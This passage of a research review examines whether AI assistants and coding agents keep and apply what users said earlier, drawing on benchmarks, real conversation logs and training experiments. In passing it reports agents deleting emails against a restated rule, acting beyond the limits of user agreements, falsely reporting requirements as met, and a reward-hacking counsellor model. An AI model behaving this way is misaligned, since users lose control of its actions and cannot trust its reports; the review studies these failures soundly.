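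A small additional model solved most of the problem. It read only the user's messages, listed any lasting rules and added the list to the summary. The summaries then kept between 90% and 95% of the rules, and models chose the right answer 93% to 96% of the time. The list would need updating whenever the user changed a rule, because an outdated list could have the same effect as the outdated note about "END".

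These high scores are consistent with DriftBench's results because a two-option question puts the forbidden choice next to the permitted one, while a research proposal requires the model to notice every conflict itself. The email agent had a more open task, and it still deleted messages in some sessions after the researchers had restated the rule. A model must retain the user's words to comply with them, but retaining them guarantees compliance only in easy cases.

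Recall can also be difficult. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) asked models about things that a speaker had identified only indirectly, such as the colour of the sofa in the room with the television. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of one set of location questions correctly with the full dialogue in its context, according to a model judge. This fell to 26% when it was given a summary instead, and to 16% when it was given excerpts found by keyword search. The models tested are small and older, but the result contrasts with the nearly perfect restatements in DriftBench, where models had the much easier task of copying out a list of rules.

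A system with stored memory can also save something the user never agreed to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with pairs of histories. In both, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user. The user accepts in one history and moves on without answering in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second, because, in Clark and Schaefer's terms, the offer became common ground only when the user accepted it.

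An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the right thing both times. With the full history, four models succeeded on 3% to 14% of pairs. With four memory systems, the best result was 23%. Tossing a coin each time to decide between acting and asking would give 25%. The full history showed whether the user had agreed, so the agents evidently didn't lack information.

More information sometimes hurt performance. Adding the assistant's past proposals to one memory system led a Qwen model to carry out 53% of ignored proposals, up from 26%. Also recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped two of the models considerably. DeepSeek's model got 7% of pairs right with the proposals alone and 41% with the user's responses included. A Gemini model stayed near zero either way.

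Here the agent treats the assistant's own words as the user's, which is a different mistake from forgetting what the user said. In the oven example, an assistant might suggest cooking in batches at weekends, get no reply to the suggestion, and later plan every meal around it.

### Statements applied where they don't belong

PrefEval, RealPref and DriftBench do not penalize a model for bringing up the user's circumstances too often. Their test questions or tasks always depend on the preference or rule, so they include nothing like the question about how long cooked rice keeps, where the user's circumstances are irrelevant.

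Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this opposite error. In some of their histories, the user accepts a proposal but limits it to certain situations. For example, a user might let the agent decline sales pitches only from companies the user has never dealt with. The agent then gets one case within the limit, where it should act, and one outside it, where it should ask. Both cases follow the same history, so the agent has to recognise when the agreement applies.

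With the full history, a DeepSeek model handled both cases correctly in 43% of pairs, a Qwen model in 30%, GPT-5.4 mini in 7%, and a Gemini model in 5%. These scores show that models often fail to adjust to the limits of an agreement. They don't measure how often an agent overstepped, because an agent that always asked for permission would also fail every pair.

Recognizing that a user has agreed to something is also different from recognizing where the agreement applies. When given an explanation of how to act on accepted and unaccepted proposals, the Qwen model became slightly better at distinguishing the two, but its score on recognizing where an agreement applies fell from 37% to 33%. The DeepSeek model got worse at both.

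An agent that exceeds its authority does more damage than an assistant that mentions an oven unnecessarily, and the two errors may have different causes. A direct test would compare answers with and without the user's statement on questions to which the statement is irrelevant. Models in PrefEval invented preferences, which suggests that the test should also include prompts that remind the model to consider the user's preferences. Such a reminder implies that a relevant preference exists, which is often untrue.

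### Finished assistants and training

These benchmarks mostly test finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training causes a failure. Even the large gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B in DriftBench doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. A low score also doesn't show that any stage did harm, because the base model might have scored even lower.

Zhao and colleagues ran one training experiment, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained Mistral 7B on answers it had written when reminded to follow the user's preferences, using 80% of PrefEval's topics. On the other topics, the trained model followed preferences better without a reminder than the original model did with a search tool that retrieved relevant parts of the conversation. The original model could already follow preferences when reminded, and training seems to have taught it to do so without the reminder.

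The gap between the preference and the question in the training conversations also mattered. Some versions of the model were trained with the preference right before the question, and others with five or ten turns of unrelated talk in between. The version trained with ten turns did much better when tested with 70 turns in between. Training on ordinary example answers can therefore teach a model to apply a stated preference, at least for questions like those in PrefEval, if the examples include the kind of gap that real conversations have. The experiment didn't include questions for which the preference was irrelevant, so the trained model may also have learned to bring preferences up too often.

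## Logs of real conversations with assistants

In the benchmarks, researchers decided what the user would say and when it would matter. Logs of real use contain what people told an assistant and how they reacted when it got something wrong. A user who has no oven and gets an oven recipe may write "I told you I don't have an oven", and researchers can count messages like that. It is harder to tell what caused them, and the count misses users who give up without complaining.

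### Corrections, questions and long answers

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations from three sources. WildChat is a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. The study used 55,344 English conversations from WildChat, one per user, and 13,100 conversations from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison, it used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant.

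The researchers looked for a wider range of grounding acts than Shaikh had with other colleagues in the earlier comparison of training stages. These matter most here:

- Repair: the user corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python."
- Reformulation: the user makes the same request again in other words.
- Restart: the user opens a new session within 30 minutes and repeats or corrects an earlier instruction.
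- Clarification: either side asks what the other meant, or clears up a possible misunderstanding.
- Follow-up: either side builds on the last message by asking for more, as in "Can you make it longer?"
- Over-answering: a reply gives more than the other side reasonably asked for.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. To check its work, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations. After a round of discussion and relabelling, their agreement (κ) was 0.71, or 71 on the scale used earlier. The model's average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.75 out of 1. The 108 messages included only 10 repairs and 7 clarifications, so the reliability of those two labels is uncertain.

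The table shows how often each act occurred. The figures for AI assistants combine WildChat and Bing Chat.

| Measure | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant turns that over-answer | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

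Users repaired or reformulated in 23% of their turns with an AI assistant and 7% with a human assistant. This combined rate is safer to use than the separate figures for repair and reformulation. The paper may have swapped those two, because it also reports that restarts, at 10.7% of WildChat sessions, were more common than repairs.

Shaikh and colleagues found that AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, as often as people playing the assistant did. The paper emphasises that AI assistants clarified only a third as often as people, but those people were the users. We can't conclude from the low rate alone that the AI assistants asked too little, though they may have, since their users had far more misunderstandings to correct.

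The gap in follow-ups is more convincing, although it also depends partly on the roles, since a user naturally asks for a longer story and an assistant has little reason to. But the gap was much smaller with human assistants. AI and human assistants differ most clearly in over-answering, which can sometimes replace a question but leaves the user to find the part that applies.

The researchers could measure restarts only on WildChat, which has user IDs. A restart may mean that the user had given up on a conversation, or only that they wanted a different version of the same story. Some restarts may even be good practice, since the paper on the split-request experiments recommends starting again with all the requirements in one message.

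Trouble also tended to continue once it had begun. When one user turn signalled trouble, the chance that the next one would too rose from 0.12 to 0.30 on WildChat and from 0.08 to 0.32 on Bing Chat. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures compounding. However, difficult requests and demanding users would produce the same pattern even if the first failure did not cause the next.

### A test of when to ask

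Shaikh and colleagues also used WildChat to build RIFTS, a test of whether assistants ask questions at the right time. They reasoned that some requests are so incomplete that the user will have to add information later, whatever the assistant says. They trained a small Llama model to forecast the user's next move from the user's message alone. This is difficult, and when given two messages, only one of which led to a particular outcome, the model picked that one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

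The researchers built the test from opening messages with correct forecasts, choosing those where the forecast was most confident. The set has 1,740 prompts in four categories. The table gives the average scores of seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Forecast for the user's next message | Example of a prompt | Reply that counts as correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
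| Signals trouble | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarifying question | 2.0% |
| Clears up something uncertain | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarifying question | 3.1% |
| Builds on the answer | A request for a blog name | A follow-up question | 1.6% |
| None of these | A request to convert a piece of code | No question | 96.1% |

Overall accuracy averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random between the three kinds of reply. A model that never asked a question would score about 24%, because that share of the test prompts required none. The seven models almost never asked one, so their low average isn't evidence that they chose badly between prompts.

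The researchers then used a forecaster to signal when Llama 3.1 8B should ask, which raised the model's accuracy to 54%. They had trained this forecaster on separate data, but they had chosen the test prompts because a similar forecaster made correct, confident forecasts for them. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary messages, where forecasts are much less reliable.

Some of the expected replies are also debatable. Many people who ask what causes tailbone pain would be happy with a list of common causes. A request to predict a football match also counts as needing clarification, partly because the models in WildChat couldn't look up current information. An assistant with web search has less reason to ask. RIFTS contains only opening messages, so it doesn't test whether an assistant uses something the user said earlier.

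Newer models seem more likely to ask for clarification, but also more likely to deliver too much. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) gave 2,000 single-message requests from WildChat to four newer models, then had three of those models flag problems in both the original and new replies. The judges flagged 39.5% of the original replies for answering without clarifying, compared with 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the judges. The share flagged for delivering too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. These are model judgements of single replies, and nobody knows how the original users would have reacted to the new ones.

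Coding agents still rarely ask users for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that software developers agreed to share. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask in about 3% of turns. Users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Agents can often find missing details in the project's files, so asking in 3% of turns might be enough if they usually found the right ones. The frequent pushback suggests that agents often miss something, but much of the pushback may be about faulty code that asking would not have prevented.

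### What a correction can mean

A repair doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant ignored the user. The user may have been unclear, changed their mind, or asked for something the assistant couldn't do. Misconceptions about the assistant's abilities seem common. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) analyses 754 WildChat conversations about Python and finds signs of at least one misconception in 450 of them. For example, some users expected the assistant to have internet access.

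Changes of mind seem to explain fewer corrections. Baumann and colleagues had a model classify each session by the user's behaviour. Users changed the goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal throughout and corrected the agent's work in detail. It is harder to tell whether a vague request or the assistant's own error caused a correction, because a request can look clear until the assistant misreads it.

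The choice of labels also affects the count. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations. They found feedback on the assistant's reply in 30 of the 34 second messages, and most feedback in later messages was negative. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot was inadequate. In Shaikh and colleagues' scheme, a similar request to make a story longer is a follow-up, which counts as progress.

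Some evidence links follow-up messages to failures by the assistant. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting people's reports on their own conversations with assistants, participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without. But not every follow-up is a complaint, since harder tasks also take more messages.

Automatic labelling adds further error. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and six possible labels, it chose the right one only 49% of the time. Their labels and instructions differed from those in *Navigating Rifts*, but the result is a reason to distrust small differences between the published rates.

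Counts of corrections also miss failures that users don't mention. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations, using summaries of problems that several models had flagged. It judged that 63% involved some kind of failure, and that in 79% of those cases the user gave no visible sign of it. Many of these conversations had only one request and reply, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In conversations of several turns, the figure was 50%.

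Some silent users don't realise that they can object. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 people about how they respond when an assistant goes wrong. Ten named loss of context as the main problem. Some repeated their input, while inexperienced users often gave up. One participant said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible". Users' impressions can't show whether the assistant had lost the information or had it and failed to apply it, but they suggest that regular users are familiar with the problem.

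### Users who have to repeat themselves

A count of users restating something the assistant should already have taken into account would be the most direct evidence of the oven error in real use. The closest studies are about programming, and their figures vary widely.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to list the breakdowns in each session that the developer had visibly objected to, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed nearly half the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

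The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the breakdowns. In one case, the developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. The 38.33% includes both constraints in the developer's latest message and those given earlier, so it is an upper estimate of how often developers had to repeat themselves.

The study's labels for causes are more specific. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.30% of breakdowns to the agent not carrying earlier context forward, for example when it went back to an old interface style or deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. In another 2.44%, the agent followed its usual practice despite an explicit constraint, for example by adding checks to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal. This is very close to what happens with the oven recipe.

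Those shares amount to about three losses of context and two overrides per 100 sessions, compared with 30 broken constraints. Another 36.49% of breakdowns fell into a residual category for clear instructions that the agent failed to follow, and 26.85% had no determined cause. The figures for lost context and overrides are probably too low, because either of these groups could include breakdowns involving remarks from earlier in the session. The cause labels were also among the least reliable, matching the experts' labels 72% of the time.

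Agents also sometimes told developers they had met a requirement when they hadn't. Of the breakdowns in which an agent misreported its own work, 27.56% also involved a broken constraint. This resembles the research proposals in which broken constraints were marked as met in the checklists.

Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them. This was true for agents both in code editors and on the command line. The rate of broken constraints may still have fallen, only more slowly than the rate of other problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards favour working code because tests can check it, while respect for a developer's wishes is harder to measure. That is plausible, but the models, products and tasks all changed over the same period.

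*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different result by searching about 16,000 agent sessions for telltale words. Users corrected the agent in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message. About 7,000 of the roughly 12,000 matches were phrases classed as signs of lost context, such as "as I said" and "forgot", while only 714 were phrases about ignored instructions.

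This suggests that lost context causes most corrections, whereas Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of breakdowns to it. Both studies include sessions from SWE-chat, although half of Lv and colleagues' sessions came from a company's internal logs. The method probably explains much of the difference. Lv and colleagues' search terms also included "again", which appears in ordinary requests such as "run the tests again". A user who writes "as I said" may also be complaining about an instruction that the agent still had in its context but did not follow.

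Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, had people label 378 programming conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. The labels specifically cover requirements from earlier turns, and a failure counted even if the user didn't complain. The most common problem, at 38.35%, was answers that left out something the user had required earlier. Ambiguous requests (3.84%) and incomplete ones (4.39%) were much rarer, so unclear requests don't seem to be the main cause.

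In one example, a user set out the steps for building a model to predict house prices, including cleaning the data, and then asked for the code. The assistant's code skipped the cleaning. The study doesn't make clear whether its percentages refer to conversations or turns, so 38.35% is not a usable estimate of how often this happens. The logs are also from older models.

These studies show that assistants in real use contradict or leave out things that users have already told them. They don't provide a reliable rate, and they offer little evidence on everyday subjects such as cooking, where users may mention their circumstances only in passing. Better detectors could help. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that looks for users repeating a request, with phrases such as "As I said earlier..." To measure the oven error, a detector would also have to find the original remark and check that the user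 hadn't changed it since.

### Why logs can't isolate training

These logs cover only assistants that had finished training, so they can't show what any one stage of training changed. Different assistants also attract different users and tasks, so a higher correction rate for one wouldn't show that its training was worse. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models because most of their logs didn't record which model had written the replies.

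Logs could still supply realistic material for a controlled experiment. Researchers could find conversations in which a user had to repeat something, cut each one just before the assistant's mistake, and have versions of one model from each stage of training write the next reply. The user's later complaint would show what the reply needed to take into account. Comparing each version's replies with and without the user's original remark in the conversation would show how much that version used it.

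Final messages that depend heavily on earlier ones would be especially useful. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the invented example of a user who wants a travel laptop, adds a budget and a need for Linux, rejects one model and finally asks, "Which is better?" The experiment couldn't estimate how often such failures happen, because it would use only conversations in which an assistant had already failed. The test copies would also have to continue from another model's replies, which might affect some copies more than others.

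## Experiments that change what preference training rewards

If preference training makes assistants worse at using what a user has said, the cause could be the method itself or the answers it rewards. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the method and changing the preferences. Several groups have done something like this, and most report improvements. An improvement shows that training can teach the behaviour, but not that ordinary preference training damaged it, because the model might have been just as bad at it beforehand. The most informative experiments train copies of one model in the same way and vary only which replies are preferred.

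Ordinary preference data could be improved. *MUSIC* (2025) describes a public set of 80,000 preference pairs that developers have used for several leading reward models. Most of the pairs contain a single request, and in the longer ones, the two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues, who blame the shortage of clarifying questions on raters who judge single replies, tested a remedy in 2024. They used factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several meanings. Suppose two users ask the same question about football, one meaning soccer and the other American football. The labelling then works like this:

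1. A model that has learned to ask clarifying questions writes six candidates.
2. A second model plays each user and replies to each candidate according to what that user meant.
3. A third model reads the exchange and answers the original question.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who got the answer they expected.
5. DPO trains the first model towards the higher-scoring candidate in each pair.

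Asking whether the user means soccer or American football can satisfy both users, while a direct answer scores 50% because it can satisfy only one. In a version where direct answers competed with the questions, the researchers broke ties in favour of the direct answer so that training wouldn't reward needless questions.

For comparison, they used an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to choose between the same candidates. With three base models, DPO on the outcome labels gave F1 scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than DPO on the reward model's labels. The paper's main reported gain of about 5% refers to this difference.

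The comparison is close to ideal because the candidates and the algorithm stayed the same. But the outcome labels also relied on the known correct answers, which the reward model did not have, so looking ahead may not explain the whole gain. The simulated users may also have contributed to it. On questions with only one meaning, which needed no clarification, Llama 3 scored 42.9 when it asked first and 31.2 when it answered directly. The simulated user knew the answer, and the researchers discarded replies that contained it, but other replies could still have given hints.

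These scores come from models that always asked. The training evidently taught Llama 2 much less about when to ask than about what to ask. When it could choose between asking and answering, it scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 when it always asked. In 53.7% of cases, its choice agreed with people's labels of whether the question was ambiguous, and choosing at random would have agreed in 52.1%.

A model can also learn to ask good questions and then make poor use of the answers. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), Mistral 7B questioned a model playing a person with a hidden profile. GPT-4, which could see the profile, wrote an ideal answer to the person's request. The researchers simulated ten conversations, kept the one that made this answer most likely, and fine-tuned Mistral on it. Training on the questions alone made Mistral worse at answering. When they also trained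 it on its own final answers, judges preferred its new answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. This was supervised fine-tuning on selected conversations rather than preference training, but any reward that covers only the question has the same risk.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea to writing documents, coding and solving maths problems. Before rewarding a reply, they simulate what might follow it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, and the conversation runs on for up to two more turns. They do this three times for each reply and average the results:

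reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to 1, and a judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a program that also removes common words, which the user never requested. Another asks about the user's preferences first. A judge that saw only these replies scored the program higher because it looked more complete, but the forward-looking reward was higher for the question.

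The researchers used this reward to pick the best of several GPT-4o replies at each turn, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting conversations with SFT or DPO. They then continued training it on its own replies. The table compares the final DPO version with Llama before this training, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. Document scores measure word overlap with a target article, and the other task scores are percentages of correct solutions.

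| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | With a prompt to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the gains are 2 to 4 points, and the largest, on maths, is eight more problems solved out of 200. The headline gain in interactivity is 46.3%, but the maths part of that figure uses the unprompted model as its baseline. If the prompted model were the baseline throughout, the gain would be about 44%.

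The interactivity scores are also weaker evidence than the task scores. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and interactivity was part of the training reward. A large gain therefore mainly shows that the training worked as intended, and is weaker evidence that users were better off.

Neither baseline had any training on these tasks, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. In a further experiment on the document task, Wu and colleagues compared training on three rewards that considered only the current reply with training on rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead. One of the current-reply rewards combined task success, length and interactivity in the same way as the forward-looking ones. The forward-looking rewards produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity.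 This is good evidence that looking ahead helped in simulation, at least for documents.

The researchers also tested whether the model had learned when to ask for clarification. After training it on code, they gave it ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. Before training, the figures were 16% and 10%, a difference of 7 points. The model had become better at telling the two apart, but it also asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions.

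In the user study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the unprompted model and spent 10.4% less time. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so much of the time saved probably came from shorter or easier exchanges. The instructions also told people to share their ideas gradually instead of pasting in all their notes, which suits an assistant that asks questions.

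Asking more questions can also take more time. CollabLLM's users spent 15.6% less time than users of the prompted version, which means the prompted version took about 6% longer than the plain model. One user of the prompted version complained that it kept asking the same questions. At least one participant had a similar problem with CollabLLM, saying it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". The reward encouraged the model to collect information but included no separate check that it used what it already had. Failing to use that information would lower the reward only if it hurt the final result, lengthened the conversation or led the judge to give a lower score.

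### Simulated users and model judges

An assistant may learn to please a simulated user in ways that don't help real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a small Qwen model with the same algorithm and judges and varying only the simulated user. For one copy, a model played the user from a written description, as in CollabLLM. For another, the researchers fine-tuned a model on real users' messages from WildChat to play the user.

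The copy trained with the role-playing user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that user. But in a study with 283 people, it did no better than the untrained model, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The copy trained with the more realistic user won 58.1%. Some participants commented that the untrained model lost track of earlier details in longer conversations, and several described the successful copy as more engaged or more personal. These comments fit the idea that training with realistic users helps a model keep track of what people say, though the study didn't measure that directly.

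The result gives reason to distrust gains that appear only in simulation. It doesn't refute CollabLLM's user study, in which people did benefit from a model trained with a role-playing user. The two experiments used different models, and Suh and colleagues rewarded only the judges' ratings, while CollabLLM's reward also depended on whether the task succeeded. A measure of success that doesn't come from a judge may make it harder for the model to earn a high reward through pleasant conversation alone.

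Assistants have an easier time with models that play the user than with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of these simulated users with 451 people. The models were too cooperative and too uniform, rarely became frustrated and gave more positive feedback, and assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated users can still be useful for comparing finished assistants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), those with detailed profiles gave results that correlated at over 0.7 with human ratings. Flaws in a simulated user matter more in training than in ranking, because the assistant has thousands of chances to learn behavior that the simulated user rewards by mistake.

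Good human raters don't remove this risk. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but the model's score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

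By the end, about 60% of the counsellor model's replies began with "Okay". It had also learned to ask several questions at once and to end with a question that offered two options. Each habit can look attentive in a single reply, but becomes mechanical when it appears regardless of what the person has said. Training over several turns with a simulated patient didn't prevent the decline. Retraining the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that penalised these habits didn't prevent it either, because the counsellor model mostly developed new ones.

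Adding a second model that looked for such habits during training and wrote new penalties for them did help. The final benchmark score with these penalties was 3.80. Judge models also scored the benchmark, although scores from three different judges all showed that the penalties helped. The study didn't test whether the trained model used patients' earlier statements. Still, a reward for clarifying questions or for mentioning a user's circumstances could go wrong in the same way.

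### Learning from what users write next

Real users' next messages can also show whether a reply was good. A user who writes "I told you I don't have an oven" has identified a mistake without rating the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method for training models on such messages without preference pairs or a reward model.

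The method gives the model the same conversation twice, once as it was when the model replied and once with the user's next message added as a hint. It then goes through the original reply token by token and calculates how much the hint changes each token's probability:

signal = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the reply before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the model gave the word "oven" a 50% probability in its recipe, but only 1% once it could see the complaint. The signal is the natural logarithm of 0.01/0.5, about −3.9, so training would push strongly against "oven" in that conversation. The conversation includes the user's original remark, so the model could learn to act on that remark before anyone complains.

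The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, most of which they chose because the user had given some kind of feedback. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on checkable instructions. They also trained Olmo 3 7B starting from its SFT and DPO versions. Both improved slightly on AlpacaEval, by 0.9 and 1.4 points, so the method still helped after DPO.

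These benchmarks mostly contain single requests, so they don't measure whether the models became better at using earlier remarks. The researchers also cut each training conversation to its last five messages. The oven conversation would just fit, since it has five messages up to the request for a recipe. In a slightly longer chat, the cut would remove the remark that the complaint refers to, and training would teach the model to avoid ovens when the reason was no longer in the conversation.

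The same problem arises when the user's next message contains something new. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email to a colleague, then asks for a formal tone. The calculation penalises the informal words in the first draft, even though the user had not yet asked for a formal one. This may be a reasonable guess about one person's future emails, but training across many users could teach the model to assume the most common follow-up request. The method could also teach a model to abandon correct answers if users dispute them, and the researchers warn that people might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

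In a further experiment, a simulated user who liked short, casual answers trained Qwen3 4B through ordinary replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But it adapted through weight changes over many exchanges, which is much slower than taking account of a correction in the next message. Qwen3 8B both played the user and judged the answers.

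### Adapting to one user over many turns

An assistant that keeps a profile of its user has to decide which remarks should change it. If a user without an oven says they can use a friend's tonight, the assistant can suggest a recipe that needs one for tonight, but not for next week. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a method for making this decision. CORE stores the probability of each possible value for each of the user's attributes, and decides whether a new remark should update the profile, wait for more evidence or have no effect.

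CORE first learns these decisions from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards making the right decision about the profile (35% of the weight), keeping the profile accurate (30%), answering well (25%) and clarifying at the right times (10%). The table compares versions of Llama 3.2 3B with similar training budgets. GPT-5.1 judged how well the answers suited the user. In ALOE, the user's preferences emerge during the conversation, and PersonaChat tests whether the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of users.

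| Version | ALOE | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 22.0 | 42.0 |
| SFT | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| CORE | 82.9 | 76.5 |

DPO did far better than SFT on ALOE, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training inherently makes models neglect their users. But its advantage on PersonaChat was only 2 points, so much of what the model learned may not have carried over. The first row is a finished assistant that had already been through preference training, so the table can't show what that original training did.

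CORE's lead over DPO doesn't show the effect of a better reward alone, because CORE also has extra components and learns from labels for the user's profile. When the researchers removed the component that acts on the update decisions, the ALOE score fell only to 78.8, still more than 14 points above DPO, so most of CORE's advantage must come from something else, such as its labelled examples or the rest of its reward.

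CORE also kept to a user's established preferences more often when later messages were ambiguous or put pressure on it, scoring 80.8 against 71.9 for the best competing method. It could still accept a clear, lasting change immediately. People who had complete conversations with both systems rated CORE 11.7% higher overall. The difference was larger for consistency and handling ambiguity than for general answer quality, so it is less likely that they just preferred a more fluent model.

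### Rules that the user adds and withdraws

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of preferences matters. Its simulated user adds, changes and withdraws rules about the form of the answer, such as using only capitals or staying under 80 words. In half the conversations, the user also asks about something unrelated and then returns to the original task.

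Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 89% of the active rules at the first turn but only 65% at the eighth. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, since later turns usually have more active rules and some are hard to combine. When the model was asked to list the active rules before answering, it obeyed 59% of them over the whole conversation, down from 79% without the list, and its list was exactly right only 0.3% of the time.

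Varshney and Yadav could train the model to do better because a program wrote all of the user's changes. The program could keep an exact record of which rules were active and which the user had withdrawn. The training labels come from this record and from simple programs that check whether an answer obeys each rule, so no person or judge model has to assess the answers.

In the first of three training stages, SFT teaches the model to write the record from the conversation and to answer correctly when it has the record. In the second, the model writes both the record and the answer for new conversations, and SFT continues on the turns where both were right. The third stage is DPO on 931 pairs, in which the winning answer gets everything right. In about 70% of the pairs, the losing answer follows a rule the user has withdrawn, and in the rest it breaks an active rule.

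The table shows results on 300 new conversations, which include types of rule the model had not trained on. A conversation counts as error-free only if every answer obeys all the active rules and follows none of the withdrawn ones.

| Version | Error-free conversations | Active rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Same model, given the active rules every turn | 39.0% | 87.7% | 14.8% |
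| After both SFT stages | 32.7% | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| SFT, then DPO on active-rule pairs only | 31.7% | 88.1% | 28.4% |
| SFT, then DPO with half the labels swapped | 32.0% | 84.9% | 24.2% |
| SFT, then DPO on both kinds of pair | 37.0% | 83.4% | 9.4% |

SFT made the model better at obeying active rules but nearly doubled how often it followed withdrawn ones. With familiar types of rule, the model's written record of which rules still applied was exactly correct 92% of the time, but it still often followed rules it had just listed as withdrawn.

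The three DPO versions started from the same model and used the same settings. Training on pairs about active rules alone made the model follow rules more often, including withdrawn ones. Training on pairs that included withdrawn rules greatly reduced that error. Swapping half the labels removed the benefit, so extra training on similar conversations can't explain it. Preference training could therefore improve or worsen how the model handled rule changes, depending on which mistakes the rejected answers contained.

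None of these versions used ordinary preference data, so the experiment can't show what ordinary training does. It does suggest that a developer's well-meant data could improve application while making updating worse, if the pairs often reward following an instruction and seldom reward dropping one.

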